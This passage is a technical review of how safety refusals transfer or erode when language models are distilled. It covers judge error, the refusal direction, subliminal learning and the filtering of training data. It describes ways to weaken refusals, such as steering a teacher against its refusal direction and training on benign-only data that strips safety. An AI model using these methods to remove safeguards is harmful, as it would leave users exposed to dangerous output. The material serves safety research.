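where p is the observed rate. Take the first example again, with 440 prompts and 100 human labels of each kind. The corrected 25% has a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 33%. In this case uncertainty about the false-positive rate contributes slightly more than the limited number of prompts does, so a tester who can afford more labelling should spend most of it on harmless answers.

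The formula doesn't help when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that an observed rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people check independently, since a judge that misses everything would also report 0%. Having someone read a sample of the answers the judge passed would provide that check.

Comparing models is riskier still, because a tester may measure the judge's errors on one model and apply them to both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tried this with quiz answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With shared error rates, the corrected comparison put Gemma 3 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded zero.

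Fiedler didn't test safety judges, but the same thing could easily happen with a student that has picked up its teacher's longer, more confident style. Suppose the true harmful-answer rate is 20% both before and after copying, and the judge always catches 90% of harmful answers. If it wrongly flags 5% of the starting model's harmless answers and 20% of the student's, the observed rate rises from 22% to 34%. People should therefore label a sample of answers from each model.

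### Rates by type of harm

A student model can keep refusing requests about weapons but stop refusing requests about fraud, and an overall refusal rate would not show the difference. Quan and colleagues' worst model had a harmful share of 50.7% overall but 71.8% in one category. To find these differences, testers sort prompts by a hazard taxonomy, a fixed list of types of harm. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories in four groups: hate speech, help with crimes and torts, potentially inappropriate topics, and advice that needs a qualified professional. Zhou and colleagues used only four categories.

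The rate of harmful answers in a category should be calculated as a fraction of the prompts asked in that category. Some reports instead give each category's share of all harmful answers, which can mislead. Suppose a tester asks 50 prompts about fraud and 50 about violence. The starting model gives 10 harmful answers in each category, and the student gives 40 on fraud and 10 on violence. Violence's share of the harmful answers falls from half to a fifth, which makes the student look safer on violence, but both models give harmful answers to 20% of the violence prompts.

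An answer that consists of a fake bank email might count as fraud, impersonation and a breach of privacy. The tester can count it once under each label, but the category counts will then add up to more than the number of harmful answers. If the categories describe the answers instead of the prompts, each category's rate should be a share of all the prompts asked, because any prompt could have produced an answer with that label.

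Small categories are the main weakness of this kind of table. Suppose a student gives harmful answers to all 5 prompts in a category. The textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is then 100% plus or minus nothing, which can't be right. The Wilson interval behaves better:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

When every answer is harmful, the interval's lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), which here is 5/8.84, or about 57%. So a student that gave a harmful answer every time may have a true rate of harmful answers not far above half. With SORRY-Bench's 10 prompts per category, 3 harmful answers give an interval from 11% to 60%. Jahan and Sun's medical tables, which divide 50 prompts by category, have the same problem. In a table of 44 such intervals, about two on average will miss the true rate, so the most striking category may well be due to chance.

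Judges also err more in some categories than in others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. A student's low measured rate of unsafe financial advice could therefore reflect the judge's failure to spot it as much as the student's caution.

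### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, the exact McNemar test can compare their safety using only the prompts on which the outcomes differ. If the models are equally safe, either one is equally likely to have given the safe response to each of these prompts. Zhou and colleagues used the test to compare two wordings of the same requests on one model. When they translated the requests into Chinese, GPT-4o-mini's responses changed from safe to unsafe on 24 prompts and from unsafe to safe on 2. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 95,000 tries.

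Pairing the two models' scores by prompt can make a gap detectable when it otherwise would not be. Refusal rates of 40% and 45% on 440 prompts differ by 22 prompts, and the standard error of that gap is 3.3 percentage points if the scores are treated as independent. If one model alone refused 30 prompts and the other alone refused 8, pairing lowers the standard error to 1.4 points and the gap is clear. If those counts were 120 and 98, the standard error would stay at about 3.3 points. The paired test has little power when the models differ on few prompts. With 26 such prompts, the median in Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, it reliably detects only splits of about 78% to 22% or wider. Pairing also does not remove the variation between training seeds.

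Both models must also receive the same wording. Zhou and colleagues tested models on four rewordings or translations of each request. Of the requests that the models handled safely in the original wording, between 5% and 13% drew a harmful answer in at least one of the four variants. Repeating the original request at temperature 0 never changed the verdict in the two models they checked, so the change in wording was responsible. A student may pass on one phrasing and fail on another, so testing several phrasings will find more of the refusals it has lost.

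### A measure of inheritance

A tester who wants one number for how much of the teacher's behaviour reached the student can divide the student's gain in refusal rate by the gap it had to close:

inheritance = (student − starting model) / (teacher − starting model).

In the earlier example of a teacher at 95%, a raw starting model at 5% and a student at 60%, inheritance is 55/90, or 0.61. A value of 0 means no change from the starting model, and 1 means the student matches its teacher.

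The ratio needs no correction for judge error if the judge errs equally on all three models. Such errors shift every rate by the same amount and shrink every difference by the same factor, so they cancel in the ratio. If the judge errs differently on each model, the ratio can be biased.

The score is unreliable when the teacher and the starting model refuse at similar rates. If the starting model is an assistant that refuses 90% of the time instead of a raw model that refuses 5%, the same student scores −30/5, or −6. The sign is informative but the size isn't, because on 440 prompts the 5-point gap in the denominator could easily be 2 points or 8. If the teacher refuses less than the starting model, a positive score means the student has inherited the teacher's permissiveness. For example, a student that falls from 90% to 70% while copying a teacher at 50% scores 0.5.

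Two opposite effects can also cancel out in the ratio. Training might destroy 30 points of retained refusals while the teacher's answers add 30 points of inherited ones, which would make the ratio zero. Using a student trained on human answers as the baseline, instead of the starting model, helps because training did much of the same damage to that student. If the teacher's refusals come partly from an outside filter, the denominator includes behaviour that the model itself never had.

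Two models can refuse at the same rate but refuse different prompts. A stricter test uses only the prompts that the teacher refused and the student answered before distillation, and measures what share of them the student refuses afterward. To estimate the teacher's effect, the tester should subtract the share refused by a student trained on human answers.

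## Why a student loses or keeps refusals

Researchers offer four main explanations for what happens to refusals during copying. The training data may contain no refusals for the student to learn. Training may overwrite refusals that the starting model already had. The student may still recognize that a request is harmful but no longer refuse it. Finally, the teacher's answers may carry traces of its tendency to refuse, even when they are about harmless topics. Several of these can happen in the same student, but they lead to different predictions, so experiments can partly distinguish them.

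All four depend on how training on one prompt changes behaviour on another. Let x and y be a harmless prompt and its answer, x′ a harmful prompt and r a refusal of it. A small training step of size η on the harmless pair changes the log-probability of the refusal by about

Δ log p(r | x′) ≈ η ∇log p(r | x′) · ∇log p(y | x).

Each gradient is the change in the weights that would most quickly make that text more likely. If the two changes largely agree, the product is positive and the refusal becomes more likely; if they conflict, it becomes less likely. Tiny effects from many pairs can add up. If each of 1,000 harmless pairs lowered the refusal's log-probability by 0.001, its probability would fall from 0.95 to about 0.35.

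### Missing coverage

A student trained only on harmless prompts gets no examples of when the teacher refuses. Jahan and Sun describe benign-only distillation as copying a medical model's abilities "while stripping safety mechanisms", a phrase that covers both base models, which have no refusals to strip, and safety-trained models, which do. The missing examples are enough to explain why a base model doesn't learn to refuse, but not why a safety-trained model would stop refusing. For that to happen, training has to counteract the weights that make it refuse.

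Adding the teacher's refusals to the training data would test whether the student loses refusals because the data lacks examples of them. If so, the student should refuse more after the addition, especially on the topics the new examples cover.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* comes close to this test, although its students could already refuse. Its training set held the teacher's answers to 28,190 harmful prompts, and a judge model classed 57% of the answers (about 16,000) as plain refusals. None of the three students became safer overall, and Gemma's harmful-answer rate quadrupled, so a shortage of refusals can't explain these results.

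When the researchers kept only the plain refusals and dropped the boundary answers, Llama's harmful-answer rate fell from 12.5% before training to 5.9% after it, and Qwen's fell from 5.7% to 4.0%. Gemma's still rose, from 5.0% to 12.0%. Examples of refusing can evidently reduce harmful answers, but they don't always do so.

There is also evidence that a student can keep its refusals without such examples. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, the control students trained on an unmodified teacher's answers to at most 1,000 harmless prompts. They then gave harmful answers to 2% (Llama) and 6% (Qwen) of the test prompts, against 1% and 4% for their teachers. However, teacher and student were apparently the same model, so this is very similar to the own-answers run described earlier, which should do little damage in any case. A teacher with a less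 familiar style might have done more damage.

### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old ability while they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Later studies usually cite *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) for the effect of this forgetting on safety. The multilingual study credits that paper with showing that even entirely benign datasets, curated by people, can weaken a model's safety training.

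If forgetting is the cause, refusals should weaken no matter who wrote the training answers, but weaken less when the student trains on its own answers. The control runs described earlier support both predictions. Training on human answers often weakened refusals as much as distillation did, and Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers did far less damage. Forgetting is the best supported of the four explanations, at least for students that were safety-trained before distillation.

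Fraser and colleagues' result points to unfamiliar content as one cause of lost refusals, and the format of the training data seems to be another. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* kept the harmless training data fixed and varied only the share of examples that carried chat markers. Gemma's harmful-answer rate on SORRY-Bench was 19% with markers on none of the examples, 39% with markers on half, 44% with markers on 80%, and 51% with markers on all of them. Adding markers to half the examples therefore produced about two-thirds of the full increase. Llama's results on HarmBench fell before rising, at 30%, 23%, 25% and 40% for the same four shares.

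The researchers propose that a model learns to refuse when those markers are present, so thousands of compliant answers in the same setting weaken the association. When they tested the students with one type of marker removed at a time, no single type accounted for the loss in all three model families.

It is less clear whether lost refusals are part of a general decline. The multilingual study calls forgetting the most significant contributor to its results and cites lower scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama fell from 70.4% to 62.6%, Gemma from 60.6% to 53.0% and Qwen from 92.1% to 87.5%. But Llama's and Gemma's maths scores fell by almost the same amount, while their harmful-answer rates rose by 1.4 and 16.6 points respectively. When Llama was trained on plain refusals alone, its maths score fell further, to 61.5%, but it gave less than half as many harmful answers as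 before training. A maths score is therefore a poor guide to whether refusals have survived, and the two losses may have different causes.

The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports something similar for other skills. Off-model SFT is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by another model. Several students were trained on different teachers' answers to Alpaca's chat prompts. They mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions and on following instructions, but some became much worse at hard maths problems, by amounts that depended on the pairing of student and teacher. The losses seemed to fall mainly on tasks that need long chains of reasoning. Students often lose refusals even though refusals are short, which suggests that safety training is unusually easy to undo. The multilingual study cites research on the internal workings of networks (interpretability)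 that describes safety training as a fragile "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. In Llama-2-7B the list has 4,096 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a model's decision to refuse depends largely on one direction in that space. To find the direction, a researcher averages the activations over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, then subtracts:

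v = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless).

Steering makes the model refuse more by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it runs, or refuse less by subtracting one.

Copying might weaken refusals by damaging this direction. If so, the direction should change most in the students that lose the most refusals. The prompt-template study computed the direction in each student before and after distillation and compared the two using cosine similarity, where 1 means no rotation and 0 means a right angle. It also measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts were along the direction. The table shows these results alongside the harmful-answer rates on HarmBench.

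| Student | Chat markers in training | Similarity to old direction | Separation, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Yes | 0.53 | 369, 176 | 11.6%, 19.6% |
| Gemma 2B | No | 0.99 | 369, 356 | 11.6%, 14.3% |
| Llama 3B | Yes | 0.75 | 20.4, 18.5 | 12.2%, 39.8% |
| Llama 3B | No | 0.97 | 20.4, 20.9 | 12.2%, 29.8% |
| Qwen 3B | Yes | 0.54 | 118, 83 | 17.7%, 30.8% |
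| Qwen 3B | No | 0.99 | 118, 111 | 17.7%, 17.8% |

The paper emphasises that, within each family, the student whose refusal direction rotated more also gave more harmful answers. But rotation doesn't explain every loss of refusals. When Llama trained without markers, its harmful-answer rate more than doubled, even though its refusal direction hardly moved and the separation grew slightly. An intact refusal direction evidently isn't enough to keep a student refusing.

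The measurements also have two weaknesses. First, the harmless prompts came from Dolly, the same dataset the students trained on, so their activations would probably shift whether or not refusals were affected. Second, the study scaled v to length one before measuring along it, so the "separation" is the distance between the two averages and ignores how widely individual prompts scatter around them. If the distance and the scatter both halve, harmful and harmless prompts are as easy to tell apart as before.

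### Recognising harm without declining

A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts might represent either the harmfulness of a request or the decision to refuse it. In a safety-trained model the two normally occur together, so averages over these prompts can't show which one the direction represents. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated them by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses, using two Llama models and one Qwen model, all safety-trained.

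At the last token of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests that a model went on to accept resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last template marker before the answer, they resembled those for accepted requests. The models seem to detect harm while processing the request but determine whether to refuse only at the markers. This fits the drop in Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench from 96% to 59% when the markers were left out, and the finding that harmless training damages refusals most when it includes the markers.

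Zhao and colleagues then computed a separate direction at each place. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. To check that they have different effects, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, where the correct answer is "No", pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to promote refusal wording, regardless of whether the model represents the request as harmful.

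The two are still connected. In Llama 3, pushing harmless requests along the harmfulness direction at the most effective layer made the model refuse 94% of them. The effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen. A student could lose this connection and keep its sense of harm, and one of the experiments suggests that fine-tuning can do exactly that. The researchers scored how harmful a request appeared to the model, using

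harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)],

where h is the activation at the end of the request and each μ is the average for one kind of request. They then fine-tuned the models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not trained on, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed.

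There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to copied models. First, Zhao and colleagues trained on harmful examples, which teach compliance directly, whereas benign-only distillation trains on a much larger body of harmless text and could alter more of the model. Second, they report that the refusal representation, like the harm score, changed little after fine-tuning. If that is right, a model can lose its refusals with little change in either measurement, so neither one shows where the fault is.

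The original models did not detect harm reliably either. On harmful requests they had accepted, the harm score was positive 94% of the time for Llama 2, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen.

Anyone with a student's weights can test the idea by computing harm scores before and after distillation. A drop in refusals with steady scores means the student still recognises harmful requests but refuses fewer of them. If the scores drop too, it has also become worse at recognising them.

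### Subliminal learning

The remaining explanation is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) named and demonstrated with a modified teacher in *Subliminal Learning*. For refusals, this would mean that a teacher's answers about an unrelated topic, such as bread, could make a student more or less willing to help with a crime.

A short calculation shows how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀. Say the modification moved the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. For any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference moves its weights by ηJᵀJδ. Multiplying that movement by δ gives

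δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to the trait, moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was. The calculation assumes that the student and teacher start from the same weights, that the changes are small, and that the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs, which collected text only approximates. If the starting weights differ, δ has no particular meaning for the student, and matching outputs isn't guaranteed to transfer the trait.

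König and colleagues note that the 2025 work suggests subliminal learning may fail between models with fundamentally different architectures. This matters for extraction because someone copying a closed commercial model rarely has its starting weights. But a company making a smaller version of its own model, or a hobbyist copying one fine-tuned Llama into another, may well have a close match.

### How much of a teacher's weakness reaches the student

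König and colleagues set out to measure the size of the effect for refusals. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ran the following steps for each:

1. They computed the refusal direction from 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts.
2. They steered the teacher against that direction at five strengths, α = −0.05 to −0.25, across eight of its middle layers.
3. They collected answers of up to 256 tokens to 1,000 harmless prompts, from the unsteered teacher and at each strength, always taking the likeliest next token.
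4. They threw out repetitive or broken answers and kept only prompts with usable answers from both the steered and the unsteered teacher.
5. They trained one student on each set with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights, going through the data three times.
6. They tested teachers and students on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

The transfer ratio τ is the rise in the student's harmful-answer rate divided by the rise in the teacher's:

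τ = (student of steered teacher − student of unsteered teacher) / (steered teacher − unsteered teacher).

It resembles the inheritance score described earlier, but its baseline is a student trained the same way with an unweakened teacher, which removes most of the ordinary forgetting from the result. The table gives harmful-answer rates in per cent.

| Steering α | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama τ | Qwen τ |
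|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| −0.05 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The ratios in the α = −0.05 row are uninformative because each rests on a difference of one prompt. In the lower rows, the effect is hard to dismiss. At α = −0.20, the Llama student gave 25 harmful answers, with a 95% interval of 17.5% to 34.3%, while the control student's interval was 0.6% to 7.0%. Each figure comes from a single student, but the 23-point gap is well beyond the nine-point spread that Fraser and colleagues saw between seeds. The Llama result at α = −0.25 is harder to interpret because the judge marked 19% of that teacher's test answers as degenerate.

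The researchers interpret the Llama results as a threshold, with the student resisting until the teacher is badly compromised, whereas Qwen's student weakens along with its teacher. They argue that the threshold can't come from a weak signal at mild steering, because Qwen picked up the trait at the same mild settings. The table doesn't support this. At α = −0.05 and −0.10, Qwen's students gave only one and six more harmful answers than the control, which could easily be chance. The settings aren't equivalent either, since each model's direction has its own length and α = −0.10 weakened the Qwen teacher more than the Llama one. The contrast at α = −0.15 is better evidence. At that setting, the Llama teacher gave harmful answers 45% of the time and its student 5%, compared with 59% and 25% for Qwen.

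The transmission may not really be hidden, because suppressing refusal probably changes a teacher's answers to harmless questions in ways a reader could see, such as fewer warnings and more eager openings. A student that learned those habits from the text would become more compliant by ordinary imitation. The study filtered out broken answers but not differences in tone. It also didn't test steering along a random direction of the same size, which König and colleagues leave to future work, so some of the student's loss of refusals might come from disturbing the teacher at all rather than from suppressing refusal specifically.

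Training a student from another model family on the same answers would help show why the first student lost its refusals. If the new student kept its refusals, the first student's loss would probably be due to the starting weights it shared with its teacher. If the new student lost them too, the cause would be something in the text that any model could learn.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) provides some supporting evidence from agents, models that take actions through software tools. In one setting, students trained on filtered data from unsafe teachers showed the unsafe behaviour 34.3 percentage points more often. In a second setting, where the tools actually ran, the increase was 20.0 points over a control whose data had the same format. Results varied widely between seeds. The student scored close to the baseline on MMLU, a broad knowledge test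 (65.7% against 68.4%), and on GSM8K (73.2% against 70.4%), so a general decline in ability can't explain the change.

In all these experiments, the teacher passes on a weakness. The transfer ratios don't measure the reverse case, which a provider would hope for, where a student with no refusals learns them from the harmless answers of a teacher that refuses reliably. A raw Llama trained on a safe Llama's answers about bread might inherit some caution, but a ratio of 0.25 for losing refusals gives no reason to expect the same ratio for gaining them.

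### Token probabilities compared with answers

Training a student on a teacher's token probabilities reportedly harms its safety more than training it on the teacher's text, even though the probabilities reveal more about the teacher. The multilingual study reports that *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous submission to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, tested several methods and found that all of them could make students less safe, with greater damage from token probabilities, "+50% compared to black box".

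That summary doesn't specify what the 50% is a percentage of. If training on answers raised the harmful-answer rate by 10 points, training on token probabilities might have raised it by 15 points or by 60. The multilingual study later treats the finding as proven, which is too strong because the figure is ambiguous and the paper is still under review.

In theory the two methods have the same target. If the teacher's answers are sampled from its own distribution T, the student's average loss on them is

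E[−log q(y | x)] = H(T) + KL(T ‖ q),

where q is the student's distribution. H(T) is the randomness of the teacher's answers, which the student can't affect, and KL(T ‖ q) is the gap between the two distributions, which is what training on probabilities minimises directly. With unlimited samples the two methods would converge. Any real difference has to come from limited data, from the way the collector samples, or from how far training moves the weights.

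Sampling could affect how often the student refuses. In the earlier example, the teacher declines a borderline request six times in ten. If the collector always takes the teacher's most likely next word, the collected answer will probably be a refusal. Training on that text pushes the student towards always refusing, while training on the probabilities pushes it towards refusing 60% of the time. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) supports the general idea, finding that text is better at suppressing risky deviations where the next word has to be exactly right, while probabilities are better at preserving variety where many continuations would do. The opening of a refusal is plausibly a place where the next word has to be exactly right, though the paper leaves safety to future work. This mechanism also requires harmful prompts in the training data, so it can't explain a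 difference under distillation on benign prompts alone.

According to the multilingual study, the submission's explanations are semantic drift and a rise in epistemic uncertainty on safety tests, meaning more uncertainty about the student's parameters. The study's summary doesn't say what drifts. The uncertainty claim is in slight tension with *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), which found that standard distillation makes an individual student's predictions less varied than they should be. But the same paper found that separately trained students still differ substantially from one another, which is closer to what epistemic uncertainty means. The claim and the finding could both be true if each student answers confidently but students trained the same way give different answers. In that case, refusals should disappear mainly on the harmful prompts where those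 students disagree, which a tester could check by training students with a few different seeds.

The prompt-template study comes closest to an independent comparison. It trained some students on human answers alone and others on an equal mix of human answers and the teacher's token probabilities. Without chat markers in training, adding the probabilities raised Llama's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 12% to 30%. It lowered Gemma's rate from 20% to 14% on HarmBench and from 29% to 19% on SORRY-Bench, and changed Qwen's results by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Adding the probabilities therefore did not consistently make students less safe, but this is an imperfect check because the dispute is about training on the teacher's text, and the study used human answers instead.

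That study also suggests that the teacher's probabilities can even protect a student's refusals. When Gemma trained in chat format while its teacher produced probabilities without the chat markers, its harmful-answer rate on SORRY-Bench rose only from 16% to 18%. Half of its training loss still came from human answers in chat format, and training on those answers alone had raised the rate to 53%. With markers on both sides, the rate was 51%. The researchers conclude that the student's format is the main driver, but markers on the student's side alone added only 2 points, so the large loss of refusals needed markers on both sides. Mismatched probabilities may slow the student's learning and spare its refusals as a side effect.

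A direct test would train two students from the same starting model on the same teacher answers, one on the text and the other on the teacher's probabilities at each token, and repeat both runs with several seeds.

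## Choosing and filtering the training data so that refusals carry over

A company that distils its own model, or copies another under a licence that allows it, usually wants the student to refuse what the teacher refuses. It can try to achieve this by choosing which of the teacher's answers to keep in the training data and what to add to them. Results so far conflict. Training on fifty of one teacher's refusals made three students refuse more often, while training on 28,190 answers from a careful teacher left two of three students clearly less safe.

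### The accept rule and its errors

Reading thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so distillers usually leave the job to a verifier, a model or rule that accepts or rejects each item. Let φ(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts answer y to prompt x, and 0 if it rejects it. The training loss becomes

L = −Σᵢ φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

so a rejected pair has no effect on the student. *ThinkSafe* (2026) applies this rule to reasoning models, while Jahan and Sun used a verifier to filter the test prompts for their medical model.

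Suppose a teacher gives 10,000 answers, of which 3%, or 300, are harmful. The verifier catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones, so it removes 270 harmful answers and 485 safe ones. That leaves 9,245 answers, 30 of them harmful (0.32%). In general, if h is the harmful share at the start, c the share of harmful answers caught and w the share of safe answers wrongly rejected,

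harmful share after filtering = h(1 − c) / [h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 − w)].

Raising the catch rate to 95% would halve the number of harmful answers left. Ending all wrong rejections would lower the harmful share only from 0.32% to 0.31%, so a distiller who looks only at that share could easily ignore wrong rejections.

Wrong rejections can remove most of the refusals from the training data. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 485 of the 9,700 safe answers, or 5%, and 400 of the safe answers are refusals. If the wrong rejections are spread evenly, only 20 refusals are lost. But refusals often name the dangerous thing they decline to help with, so a verifier that is sensitive to dangerous words may reject them more often. If 300 of the 485 wrong rejections are refusals, only 100 refusals remain, and they make up about 1% of the data instead of 4%. The verifier's overall error rate is 5% in both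 cases, so the loss can only be detected by counting refusals separately before and after filtering.

A filter for correct or useful answers could be worse, since it may reject every refusal as a failure to answer. Such filters can also make the student less capable. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) sampled 16 answers from each teacher and removed the incorrect ones, and students trained on the remaining answers did worse than students trained on all of them. One possible reason is that the filter removes most of the answers to the hardest questions.

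### One verifier or several

A distiller can combine verifiers. The table compares three rules for doing so on the same 10,000 answers, assuming that each verifier has the error rates above and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Harmful answers kept | Safe answers lost | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier accepts | 30 | 485 | 0.32% |
| Two verifiers both accept | 3 | 946 | 0.03% |
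| At least two of three accept | 8 | 70 | 0.09% |

Requiring both verifiers to accept an answer gives the cleanest data but discards nearly twice as many safe answers as using one. A majority vote lets through fewer harmful answers than a single verifier and also discards fewer safe ones. In practice the gains will be smaller because verifiers often make the same mistakes. If two verifiers miss the same harmful answers, adding the second removes none of the 30 that the first let through.

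Even very strict filtering doesn't guarantee a safe model. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on pictures that four judges had all called safe, and the generators still produced unsafe images. For language models, König and colleagues showed that a student can learn a teacher's weakened refusals from the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. A verifier that checks for harmful content would have accepted those answers.

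### Training on 28,190 answers from o1-mini

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* tested whether training on a large set of a teacher's safe answers would strengthen students that already refused. The prompts came from XSafety, which covers ten languages and 14 types of harm. The researchers trained the students on o1-mini's answers without applying an accept rule. If o1-mini gave harmful answers as often here as on the MultiJail test set (3.1%), the training data included about 870 harmful answers. The verifier in the example above would have cut that to about 87.

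The student models trained on the data for two epochs. The table compares their harmful-answer rates on MultiJail and maths scores on GSM8K, all in per cent, with those of students trained only on plain refusals.

| Student | Measure | Before | All answers | Plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Maths | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
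| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful answers | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Maths | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful answers | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Repeated runs confirm the damage to Gemma and Qwen. Gemma's harmful-answer rate averaged 19.7% over five runs, and Qwen's averaged 8.6%. Llama's averaged 12.4% over four runs, almost exactly its starting rate, and the 13.9% in the table was the highest rate of the four. But Llama became less coherent. Its share of safe answers fell from 77.3% to an average of 73.4%, and invalid answers made up the difference.

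The harmful-answer rate also rose in larger students, from 3.2% to 11.6% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 4.8% to 11.6% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It rose only from 6.9% to 7.7% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, slightly overcounted unsafe ones, marking 150 in a sample of 300 where people marked 136, but this difference is too small to explain Gemma's result.

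The choice of languages makes the result harder to interpret. Only four of MultiJail's ten languages appear in XSafety. The paper discusses Swahili and Javanese as languages missing from the training data, but Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai were missing too. It reports averages for three groups of languages, each with one language from the training data and two that weren't in it, so the averages can't show whether the students became safer in the languages they were trained on.

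### Boundary answers

The researchers suspected that o1-mini's boundary answers had caused much of the damage. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, classed 57.2% of the teacher's answers as plain refusals, 33.1% as boundary answers and 9.7% as neither. In one published example, a user asks whether Hitler had good ideas. O1-mini mentions motorways and employment but adds that they can't be separated from a genocidal regime. The trained Gemma student also condemns Hitler, but then lists some ideas he espoused, including antisemitism. The student seems to have learned to discuss the subject better than it learned what to say about it.

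Answer length may add to the problem. If a plain refusal averaged 30 tokens and a boundary answer 300, the 16,115 plain refusals would contain about 480,000 tokens and the 9,341 boundary answers about 2.8 million. Boundary answers would then make up 85% of the total, so the model would train mostly on long discussions of sensitive requests.

The researchers attribute the better results from training on plain refusals alone to the removal of boundary answers, but their experiment also removed the answers classed as neither, including any in which o1-mini had complied with a harmful request, and cut the training data by 43%. The smaller dataset could by itself have reduced the damage. Training on a random sample of 16,115 answers would have tested the effect of size, and putting back only the answers classed as neither would have tested the effect of removing them.

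The sorting was also rough, because the judge's instructions treated lists, bullet points and maths questions as signs of a boundary answer, so the label partly describes format. Newer teachers write boundary answers by design, so a distiller who applied the same rule to one might discard many of its best answers on sensitive subjects. A student trained only on plain refusals might also decline harmless questions, but the study didn't measure over-refusal.

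Removing boundary answers did little to restore the students' maths scores, which were still 4 to 9 points below where they started. This may be because every training prompt came from a safety dataset, so the students got no practice at ordinary tasks.

### Mixing refusals into ordinary data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions into 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote safe answers to the harmful instructions, mostly refusals, and the researchers checked them by hand. They then trained base LLaMA and Falcon models on the mixture. A few hundred safety examples, 3% of the data, made the students substantially safer without a significant loss of ability on standard tests. Too many safety examples made the students refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resembled harmful ones.

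The experiment measured safety with a model trained to score harm and with OpenAI's moderation service, rather than by counting refusals. It also started from base models, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred examples can protect refusals that a model already has. Meta had tested a larger share of safety data while developing *Llama 2* (2023), using up to about 100,000 safety examples alongside a fixed set of about 900,000 for helpfulness.

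Later studies of models that already refuse reach different conclusions about how well mixing in safety data works. *GR-SAP* (2026) found that a 10% share of safety data was enough to retain safety during fine-tuning. Where possible, half of its safety examples were difficult cases, because random sampling would have picked few of them. But in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), a Llama model trained on a news-classification task with 500 added safe examples still gave harmful answers 16% to 85% of the time across three tests. *DataRx* (2026) found that a few examples from one dataset sharply reduced harmful answers, but adding more examples sometimes increased harmful answers again. The paper suggests that the model overfitted to the few risks those examples covered.

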